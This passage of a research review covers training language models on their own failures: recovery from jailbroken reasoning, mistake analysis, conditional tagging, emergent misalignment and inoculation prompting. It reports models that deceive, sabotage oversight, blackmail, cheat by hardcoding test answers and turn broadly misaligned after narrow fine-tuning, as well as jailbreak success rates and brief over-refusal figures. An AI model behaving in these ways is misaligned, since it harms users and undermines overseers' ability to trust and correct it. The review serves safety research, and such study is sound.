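RECAP's near-perfect scores on prefilled StrongREJECT requests also look less general. When the prefill contained unsafe reasoning elicited by a jailbreak, RECAP's Llama model recovered 72.4% of the time after 50 tokens and 40.7% after a complete chain of thought. These prompts are harder than StrongREJECT's, so the two tests aren't directly comparable, but the jailbreak test may be closer to what happens when a jailbreak works.

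Self-ReSET was better at recovering in all of these tests. Its models also answered between 96.4% and 98.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, even though they were not trained on over-cautious reasoning. Rewarding helpful answers to harmless requests may therefore be enough to prevent over-refusal in some settings. On a harder attack that gradually leads the reasoning towards harm, Self-ReSET gave safe responses 23.5% of the time with the distilled Qwen model and 37% with the Llama model, compared with 2.0% and 10.5% for RECAP. Self-ReSET therefore still failed most of the time on this attack.

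### Are a model's own errors better than borrowed ones?

*Self-ReSET* attributes its lead to training on the model's own errors. The results support the method as a whole more than that explanation, because other things differed too. Self-ReSET also cuts the reasoning where it turns unsafe, instead of after a fixed 500 words, and gives priority to stored failures. It ran for three passes through the data, while the RECAP runs had six. The comparison also relies on a reproduction of RECAP, because its code wasn't public at the time.

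The reproduction of RECAP counts against a simple contrast between own and borrowed errors. Its unsafe prefills came from the distilled Qwen-7B model, which was also one of the three models trained, so that model's harmful openings were ones it had produced itself before training. Yet Self-ReSET's lead over RECAP on WildJailbreak was 16.4 points for that model and only 1.6 for the distilled Llama model, whose openings were borrowed. If ownership mattered most, the lead should have been larger for the Llama model.

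How recent the errors are may matter more than which model first made them. A model gains little from seeing old mistakes it has already learned to reject, while a store of recent failures continues to include ones it can't yet handle. Where the flawed reasoning is cut off could also explain the lead. The model can probably recover more easily from an opening that stops just as the reasoning turns unsafe than from one that stops after a plan has been chosen, and this would give it some early successes to learn from.

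Separating these explanations would take three training runs with the same cutting rule, the same number of flawed openings and the same training length. One would use another model's errors, one the model's own errors from before training, and one its own errors collected repeatedly during training. Until then, the evidence favours collecting fresh errors during training, but RECAP's results show that another model's errors can be useful too, and they are simpler to prepare because they don't need a guard running during training.

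## Can a model learn from failures that are never corrected?

The recovery methods all show the model how to recover from a mistake. In most recorded failures, such as harmful responses in chat logs, the model never recovers. A developer can still train on such a failure by explaining what is wrong with it, pairing it with a better response, or labelling it as bad. In some recent experiments, researchers do none of these and train on failed attempts at mathematics problems and agent tasks as though they were successes.

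### Explaining what went wrong

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*, trained a model to criticise harmful answers, a method they call mistake analysis. Beforehand, they asked Alpaca, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to respond to 500 harmful requests and then assess their own responses. GPT-4 rated the assessments higher than the responses, so the models could often explain what was wrong with an answer they had just given.

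The main experiment used Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model with no safety training, and 10,260 harmful requests from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Chen and colleagues prompted Alpaca to write a harmful response to each request, then told it that the response might be harmful and asked it to say why. In fine-tuning, the model is given the request and the harmful response and learns to write the critique. The prompt no longer includes the hint that the response might be harmful. The loss excludes the prompt, so the model isn't trained to write the harmful response. The training set also included 52,000 ordinary instructions and a harmless response to each harmful request, so the model learned from good examples as well as failures.

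GPT-4 judged the results on 1,523 harmful requests, with people checking its judgements.

| Training | Source of the harmful responses | Harmless rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.5% |
| Supervised, harmless responses only | – | 63.0% |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | – | 64.1% |
| Critique and revision | Alpaca | 61.3% |
| Chain of Hindsight | Alpaca | 65.7% |
| Mistake analysis | The dataset | 71.0% |
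| Mistake analysis | Alpaca | 72.4% |
| Mistake analysis, critiques by GPT-3.5 | Alpaca | 74.1% |
| Mistake analysis, Alpaca not told the response might be harmful | Alpaca | 63.3% |

Chain of Hindsight, which trains on good and bad responses along with feedback on them, used the same failures as mistake analysis but with less explanation. Mistake analysis didn't reduce helpfulness on ordinary requests, scoring 6.38 out of 10 compared with 6.27 for supervised training.

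At test time, the method also adds a reminder to the prompt to respond harmlessly, which could raise the score by itself. The run in the last row is the best check on this because it used the same harmful responses, the same number of extra records and, if the ablation kept the other settings as described, the same reminder. The only change was that Alpaca wrote its critiques without being told that the responses might be harmful, and the benefit almost disappeared. The gain therefore depends on critiques that identify the harm, and can't be explained by harmful text, longer training and the reminder alone.

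It matters less whose mistakes the model learns from. Chen and colleagues stress the advantage of using the model's own mistakes, but the gap between 71.0% and 72.4% is about 21 responses out of 1,523, which could easily be chance. Analysing both sets of mistakes gave 71.2%, no better than analysing one.

They also tested the method on ChatGLM-6B, which already had safety training, against attacks that try to replace the user's original instruction with a harmful one. The share of harmless responses was 68.4% before training, 77.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.3% after mistake analysis of the model's own errors. The test had only 136 prompts, so the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was 11 responses.

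### Does recognising harm help a model avoid it?

Chen and colleagues justify the method with Bayes' theorem. If $T$ is a label saying whether a response $y$ to request $x$ is harmful, then

$$p(y \mid x, T) = \frac{p(T \mid x, y)\,p(y \mid x)}{p(T \mid x)}.$$

Critiques train the first factor on the right, the model's ability to judge $T$ from the response. If the other two terms stay roughly fixed, a model that judges $T$ better should also be better at writing a response that fits the label "harmless", which the reminder supplies at test time.

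The theorem holds for any consistent set of probabilities, but a language model's probabilities need not be consistent. The model computes its judgement of a response and its choice of the next word from different prompts, and training can improve one without the other. In their work on long prefills, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that a harmful conversation could be identified from the model's hidden states even while the model went on writing it. Chen and colleagues also assume that harmfulness is independent of the request, which is implausible because some requests are far more likely than others to lead to harmful responses. The experiment is better evidence for mistake analysis than the proof is, but its main comparison doesn't include a run without the reminder, so the critiques may work largely by teaching the model what the reminder means.

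### What the rejected response adds to a preference pair

Preference training gives no reasons. It tells the model only that one response is better than another. One step of DPO moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta w\,\big[g(y_c) - g(y_r)\big],$$

where $g(y)$ is the gradient of the log probability of response $y$, and $w$ is the weight that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap between the two responses opens. If the chosen response is a refusal, the first term is the push that a refusal example would give. The second is the push that a failure example would give, with its sign reversed.

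As in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the reversed push applies in contexts that refusal examples leave out, so the model gets some training on what not to write after a bad start. A pair can also show differences of degree. For example, both responses to the burglary request might be refusals, with the one that suggests a locksmith preferred to the curt one. A refusal example can only present its response as correct.

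But the rejected response doesn't show the model what to write instead. Lowering the log probability of a token with probability $p$ reduces its raw score in proportion to $1-p$ and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. Suppose the model has written "Sure, here is how to get in" and gives "without" a probability of 0.6, "through" 0.3 and "no" 0.001 as the next word. If the rejected response continues with "without", a step of size 1 lowers its score by 0.4, raises the score of "through" by 0.3 and raises that of "no" by only 0.001. Most of the increase goes to "through", which also leads to burglary advice. The chosen response does provide an alternative, but only at the first word if it refuses from the start. This may help explain why DPO protected models much less than DeRTa when Yuan and colleagues gave both methods the same harmful text.

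The factor $1-p$ also makes the push weakest on the tokens that the model is most likely to write. An older method, unlikelihood training, reverses this. It maximises $\log(1-p)$ for each bad token, which lowers the token's score in proportion to $p$. A token with probability 0.6 gets a push of 0.6 and one with probability 0.001 gets almost none, so training concentrates on likely mistakes and nearly stops once they become rare.

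In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested unlikelihood as one of five ways to use feedback during pretraining. It cut toxic language considerably, but had only a small effect on leaks of personal information and on badly formatted code. When an adversary chose the prompts, the model trained this way was the most resistant to toxicity but the least resistant to leaking personal information. On the toxicity task, unlikelihood also seriously damaged the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage. These were models of 124 million parameters learning from scratch, with no paired responses, so the results don't transfer directly to DPO. They do show that making bad text less likely can have quite different effects on different kinds of bad text.

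### Labelling good and bad text

The method that did best in those experiments doesn't push bad text down at all. In conditional training, a classifier scores each sentence or line, and the trainer puts a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. The model then learns to predict the tagged text in the ordinary way. For a segment $s$ with tag $c$, and leaving out the earlier text that both terms depend on, the log probability splits into

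$$\log \pi_\theta(c, s) = \log \pi_\theta(c) + \log \pi_\theta(s \mid c).$$

The first term teaches the model to predict whether the next segment will be good or bad, and the second teaches it to write each kind of segment after its own tag. At deployment, the software starts the text with the good tag. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), adds that the software sets the probability of the bad tag to zero, so the model can't switch to the bad tag by itself.

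Korbak and colleagues trained every model on 3.32 billion tokens. On the toxicity task, the average score of the model's own text was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. Filtering out the bad documents and repeating the good ones also worked well, and was slightly better on code formatting. But on two of the three tasks, filtering moved the model furthest from GPT-3's predictions, which Korbak and colleagues used as a rough measure of general ability. Conditional training came closest to ordinary training on most tests of language ability, though not on writing programs. Its advantage over filtering is therefore mainly that the model keeps more of its general ability, because it still learns grammar and facts from text it should never imitate.

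Safety fine-tuning comes after pretraining, and the labels worked less well when they were introduced late. The best conditional pretraining run scored 0.0013 on leaks of personal information, where lower is better. When Korbak and colleagues pretrained a model normally and introduced feedback only for the last half of training, the best score was 0.0018. When they introduced it for only about the last tenth, the best score was 0.0023. Even a tenth is a much larger share of training than safety fine-tuning normally gets.

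In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a warning tag throughout harmful web text and left safe text untagged. At deployment, a search program considers several continuations at each step, discards the half most likely to lead to the warning tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest. The program relies on the model's ability to anticipate a tag, which is the first term of the split.

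After safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to undo safety training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time with tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags only in instruction tuning. Timing doesn't seem to be the only difference, since the 8% matches the result for the full recipe, which also included refusals and rewritten harmful text in pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied the timing more directly and found that starting the interventions partway through pretraining was safest with ordinary generation, while starting them at the beginning was safest with the tag-avoiding search.

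Maini and colleagues also tested the effect of removing harmful text from pretraining. Keeping only the web pages with the best safety rating raised attack success from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding harmful text rewritten to explain its context lowered it to 33.6%, then adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and finally adding essays on why certain behaviour is wrong lowered it to 20.0%. They conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The 5-point rise supports this only modestly, because the filtered set was presumably also less varied in other ways. The additions are more useful to a developer, because each turned harmful material into an example of how to handle it.

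### When the label leaks

Conditional training leaves the bad behaviour in the model and relies on a label to control when it appears. The label can be an ordinary sentence, as in inoculation prompting. The trainer adds an instruction that asks for or excuses the bad behaviour, trains on the bad responses, and removes the instruction at deployment. The model should then connect the behaviour with the instruction and not show it when the instruction is absent.

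*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on uncorrected failures can behave well in standard tests but badly elsewhere. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code, which the user had requested for educational purposes, seemed well behaved on ordinary questions. When the questions had a similar educational framing, 7.1% of the responses were misaligned. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

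Even a special token that no user would type can fail to confine unsafe behaviour to prompts that contain it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained a model with an invented quarantine token in the prompts that accompanied unsafe text. Every prompt that resembled the training prompts increased misalignment. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often did too, though the size of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Suppressed behaviour returned most strongly when a prompt put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt had produced. The model seems to have learned to respond to a range of similar contexts rather than only to the exact label, so a developer who uses labelled failures has to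 test prompts similar to the label as well as prompts without it.

### Wrong solutions with no signal at all

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, removed even the label. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from a math dataset and sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right. There were about 3,600 of each kind. They fine-tuned five models on only right solutions, only wrong ones, or both, using the ordinary supervised loss on the whole text.

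The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests and on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which were unlike the training data.

| Model | Maths: right only | Maths: wrong only | Maths: both | General: right only | General: wrong only | General: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 41.5% | 52.4% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 53.5% | 52.7% | 51.4% | 66.2% | 65.6% |
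| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 67.4% | 65.9% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 20.5% | 22.2% | 36.7% | 51.1% | 51.5% |

Training on wrong solutions worked nearly as well for mathematics as training on correct ones, and averaged 12 points better on the general tests. Training on both did about as well on the general tests as training on wrong solutions alone. This is a reason to include failures in a dataset without discarding the successes.

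Tian and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer often contains valid intermediate reasoning. They also argue that there are more ways to be wrong than right, so wrong solutions are more varied and harder to memorise. The loss fell more slowly on wrong solutions, and models trained on them spread their probability more widely over possible next words while reasoning.

Two features of the data make the result less surprising. The selection balanced the number of right and wrong solutions but didn't pair them by problem. A teacher fails more often on hard problems, so the models trained on wrong solutions probably saw harder problems. Gemini-2.5-Pro also sorted the 3,660 wrong solutions by type of error, and it put 2,599 in a category called "Evaluation System", compared with only 195 logical errors and 27 calculation errors. If the name refers to a fault in how the answer was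 checked, most of the wrong solutions may have contained no mathematical mistake.

A second set of experiments used training problems from the general-knowledge test MMLU and had a much larger share of logical errors, 4,116 out of 8,697. In this set, training on wrong solutions had a far smaller advantage outside the training domain, about 2 points on mathematics and 1.4 on other reasoning. For two of the five models, training on right solutions did slightly better on mathematics. This would be expected if many of the wrong solutions in the first set were actually sound, but the two sets differ in too many ways to confirm that explanation.

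### Failed runs from terminal agents

Failed agent runs also contain useful work. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026; not the Yang group that tested unhelpful thoughts) studied agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. They trained two smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the runs of several large teacher models. The study reports pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks.

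| Training runs | Number | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, passed | 8,100 | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, failed | 2,500 | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, passed | 8,100 | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, passed without error messages | 1,700 | 7.9% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, passed on hard tasks | 1,100 | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 12,800 passed and 2,500 failed | 15,300 | 11.8% | 24.3% |

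With DeepSeek as the teacher throughout, training on successes worked better than training on failures, by 4.5 points for the 32B student and 7 for the 8B student. In the second and third rows, 2,500 failures trained the 32B student slightly better than 8,100 successes, but those rows use different teachers. Claude's runs made the worst training data of the four teachers tested, even though Claude had the highest score on the benchmark.

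That comparison isn't matched either, because there were more than three times as many successes as failures. Two smaller sets of successes gave mixed results. The 32B student did better with 1,700 clean runs than with the failures, but worse with 1,100 runs on hard tasks. The 8B student did better with either set than with the failures. No set of successes matches the failures in both number and difficulty, so it's unclear how much a failed run is worth compared with a successful one. The results do show that the 32B student, which started at 3.4%, learned a great deal from the failures, while the 8B student learned almost nothing from them. Nobody trained a student on only the 12,800 successes from the final mixture, so it's unknown how much the failures contributed there.

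Yang and colleagues think the students learned a habit of looking before acting. Inspecting the relevant file or folder before changing it made up 2.5% of the teacher's actions in Claude's runs, 13.4% in DeepSeek's successes and 14.1% in its failures. When they left inspection-only turns in the context but masked them from the loss, the score of the 32B student trained on DeepSeek's successes fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Some of that drop comes from having less text to learn from, but masking turns with relevant inspections hurt performance more than masking the same number of turns with other inspections.

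They also told Claude to inspect its surroundings before acting and collected new runs on the same tasks. The 32B student trained on these runs scored 19.5%, well above the one trained on DeepSeek's failures. So Claude's original runs were poor training data because they were terse, and the headline comparison reflects the style of the runs more than whether they succeeded or failed.

### Is there anything to imitate in a harmful answer?

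A wrong proof may contain twenty sound steps and one bad one, and a failed terminal run may contain a dozen sensible inspections before the agent gives up. A model trained to imitate the whole text mostly imitates competent work. Harmful answers are different because the fault lies in giving the answer at all. The steps in a set of burglary instructions may all be accurate, and greater accuracy makes them more harmful. The fault affects every sentence, so averaging over many such failures won't separate the good parts from the bad.

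Greater variety, the other proposed benefit, doesn't help with plainly harmful requests either, because a model should refuse those every time. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report a safety test, so an agent could have learned careless or destructive commands from failed runs without any effect on its score.

A model fine-tuned on unlabelled harmful answers learns to imitate them. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a chat model on 100 such answers undid most of its safety training. The three signals avoid this in different ways. Mistake analysis leaves the harmful answer out of the loss, preference training trains the model against it, and conditional training trains the model to associate it with a tag.

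Some safety failures, like some wrong proofs, begin with sound steps. An agent that ends up blackmailing someone may first have read its files carefully and understood its task, and a reasoning model may correctly work out that a disguised request is dangerous before deciding to help. A developer could train on the sound part and mask everything from the bad decision onwards. The student would then learn to investigate without learning to do harm, but it would have no example of what to do at the decision itself, where it most needs guidance. Over-refusals contain even less worth salvaging. A refusal to explain how to kill a Python process contains nothing dangerous to copy, but almost nothing useful either, because the mistake is in its first few words.

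## When does training on failures make a model worse?

A model that imitates whole harmful answers gets worse quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, in batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, which is fewer than four passes through the data.

The damage was quick partly because the model's safety was shallow. The loss and its gradient were largest on the first few tokens of each harmful answer, where the model would normally have refused, and training changed its predictions most at those positions.

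No developer would deliberately build safety data this way. The stronger reason to exclude failures is that training on them can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, and ordinary tests can miss the change.

### How narrow failures spread

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Training on secure answers to the same requests had no such effect, so the flaws in the code caused the misalignment.

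Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025; not the Wang group that built STAR-1) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect isn't limited to code. For each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave it 44 prompts that might draw out bad behaviour. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

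Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model misaligned, while training on correct answers never did. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same study, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The grader supplied only a score, so the effect doesn't depend on copying bad text from another source. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Turner and colleagues showing the effect in smaller models, in which models with 14 billion parameters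 gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

Wang and colleagues explain the spread in terms of personas. A model trained on bad car advice can reduce its loss by learning to give wrong answers about cars, or by becoming more like a character who gives bad advice about everything. Pretraining text contains many such characters, so the second change may be easier to make.

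They found support for this inside GPT-4o, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active after training on wrong answers. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments on four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

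It may be hard for a model to learn the narrow behaviour without also becoming broadly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset. No schedule produced a strong run that had better broad alignment and a similar or lower training loss.

These results seem to conflict with Tian and colleagues' finding that training on wrong mathematical solutions improved general reasoning, since wrong answers in mathematics were among those that caused misalignment. But the solutions in Tian and colleagues' data were attempts at a correct answer, and many may have contained no real mistake, whereas Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to write wrong answers. A model might learn to reason from sincere attempts but learn to mislead people from deliberate errors. Tian and colleagues also report no safety test,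 so their models could have become misaligned without anyone noticing.

### How much good data reverses the change?

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure programs, then on a small number of good examples. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous response. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another subject seems to remove broad misalignment more completely than it removes the specific behavior the bad data taught.

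They also mixed good and bad examples from the start, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 75% of the programs were insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. The persona feature was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, so even a small share of failures may not be safe.

*Conditional misalignment* found that behaviour can change at these low levels too, if the test contains a cue from the training data. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

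Another experiment combined insecure code with good chat responses. The cue was a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, mixed with good chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, mixed with good chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed with good chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
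| 90% insecure code, mixed with good chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing in good data mostly hid the misalignment from the standard test. Some still appeared when the prompt included a coding cue, even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. Training on good data afterwards worked much better, which fits Wang and colleagues' advice to check the data near the end of training most carefully. But the two approaches used different amounts of data, so the order may not be the only reason. Wang and colleagues also tested their 120-example repair without a coding cue, so it may have been less complete than it looked.

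### The same answers with a different request

The main argument against excluding failures is that their effect depends on the context in which they appear. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure programs but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Those models showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions. Only the requests had changed, so they must have caused the difference. However, the GPT-4.1 results described earlier show that changing the requests doesn't fully prevent misalignment.

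Inoculation prompting deliberately uses this effect by asking for the bad behaviour only during training. Two groups published papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* in October 2025. In one, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested a simple case by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals.

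They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. When they tested the models without the instruction, misalignment almost disappeared, though the models kept the narrow behaviours they had learned. One of the datasets contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A filter that removes harmful responses would have kept all of it, yet training on it without the instruction caused misalignment.

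The content of the instruction matters. In training on the insecure code, an instruction stating that the model's programs often contain a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the bad response less surprising. Training pushes on a target token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first token of a security flaw has a probability of 0.01 under an ordinary prompt and 0.6 under a prompt that announces flawed code. The push falls from 0.99 to 0.4. The model has less to learn, and it can connect what it does learn with the instruction.

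Researchers tested this explanation by teaching a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, though it hadn't worked before the model learned the fact. The effect was weaker for a similar fact, that a character called Alice writes in capitals. These results give the explanation some support, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect.

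In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn anything useful from bad examples. They trained a 7B Qwen model entirely on programs that cheated by writing in the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation instructions they tried, the model later did better than it had before training. They think it learned Python syntax and instruction-following from these programs without learning to cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and testing isn't enough. Inoculation also reduced toxic replies, agreement with users' mistakes and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

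### Where inoculation fails

The trainer has to know about the bad behaviour in advance and find an instruction that produces it. In four comparisons, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction drew out a behaviour before training and how well that instruction prevented the model from learning the behaviour. This is a problem for models with good safety training because they tend to refuse such instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often failed to draw out either bad advice or broader misalignment before training, possibly for this reason. Its best wording, chosen from ten alternatives, asked the model to play a villainous adviser.

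Small changes in the wording of an inoculation instruction can change how well it works. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's agreement with users' mistakes, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that inoculation protects less as training continues. It made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked to. One of those two also complied with more harmful requests in general, which would be a serious drawback in safety data.

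The inoculation instruction can also become a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* tested this by training GPT-4.1 models on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of responses when asked their name in the format of those answers. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave that answer at most 1% of the time without the instruction at test time, but the rate was close to 100% with it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some models. With a different inoculation instruction, the persona returned only under very similar prompts, so the risk depends heavily on the wording.

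Training on a model's own responses may reduce this problem. In another experiment, the researchers told models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then used the responses as training data with the same instruction in the prompt. With that instruction at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time after training on its own responses and 22% after training on Qwen's. After training on its own responses, it gave no misaligned answers under harmless or opposite versions of the instruction. Training on their own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. In tests on two models, misalignment under such instructions increased as the training responses became less probable under the model, which fits Tan and colleagues' explanation.

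Inoculation may therefore work better in reinforcement learning, where models train on their own responses. According to *Conditional misalignment*, Anthropic has used it in production training, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment there.

Another drawback is that good behaviour can also become tied to the instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence of this from Riché and Warncke, and proposes adding the instruction only to examples that show the unwanted behaviour. This requires the trainer to sort the data first, which makes leaving the failures in less convenient.

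### Does text about misbehaving AI do harm?

Pretraining data also contains failures, including many stories and warnings on the web about AI systems that deceive people or escape control. A model that learns to play an AI assistant may draw on them. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed only in its text about AI. They gave the models short scenarios that each offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action.

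Before any further training, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from its training data lowered the rate to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered it to 9%. Ordinary fine-tuning narrowed the gap but didn't eliminate it. However, many of the synthetic documents described the same scenarios as the test questions.

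One critic replied that filtering out discussion of AI would also remove most of what a model knows about which AI actions are wrong. A model that had never read about reward hacking (getting a high reward by cheating instead of doing the task) might cheat less often at first. But when it did cheat and got a reward, it would be less able to recognise the behaviour as a problem and correct it. *Alignment Pretraining* doesn't recommend filtering either, and favours adding good examples. Maini and colleagues' pretraining results also support adding explanations over removing harmful text.

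The two sides overlap, because the good examples also describe bad behaviour and the reasons for avoiding it. According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which used the same synthetic data in 2026, each document describes an AI that chooses one action and explains why it avoided the alternative.

OpenAI tested the idea on a model about the size of o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI and another on the same number about misaligned AI. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which ended with reinforcement learning on tasks such as math and coding. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

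On multiple-choice questions from the original study, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On seven chat evaluations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly had similar scores, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. Training on the misaligned documents led to better results on a benchmark about concern for human wellbeing, while training on the aligned ones led to less blackmail. The three models' average scores didn't differ significantly on agent tests for secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks.

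OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may make alignment more salient to a model, whether the AI in the story behaves well or badly. If so, training on accounts of failures could help a model learn good behaviour later. The aligned documents also helped little in the agent tests, so the experiment gives no strong reason to remove accounts of misbehaviour or to add this kind of positive story.

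The test doesn't settle the wider question, because OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining and used one dataset. OpenAI notes that training on them earlier or using more data might have had a larger effect. The benefits of Anthropic's documents about its constitution did last through reinforcement learning, though Anthropic tested them on different behaviour.

Training on 340 million tokens of stories about misaligned AI did little lasting harm, yet 100 harmful answers could undo a model's safety training. The contrast is only suggestive, because the models and later training differ. It may arise because a harmful answer in the assistant's own turn trains the model to give such answers, while a story only describes what some AI did.

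### Which conditions have researchers tested?

The evidence is strongest for context, because several experiments kept the bad responses the same and changed only the prompt. The experiments with educational requests and Tan and colleagues' placebo comparison both show that the prompt can determine how far bad behaviour spreads. These experiments measured the spread mainly without cues from training, so they show that context can limit it, but not that context makes training on failures safe.

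The evidence on labels is more mixed. Tan and colleagues also tried a meaningless marker as the inoculation instruction, and it didn't prevent emergent misalignment. Korbak and colleagues' tags worked well in pretraining, where the models saw both good and bad tags throughout billions of tokens and could learn what each one meant. A label probably works only if the model already knows its meaning or sees enough contrasting examples to learn it. Nobody has shown how many contrasting examples a small safety dataset would need.

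For correction, the clearest ablation is the one in Chen and colleagues' mistake analysis, where critiques helped little unless they identified the harm.

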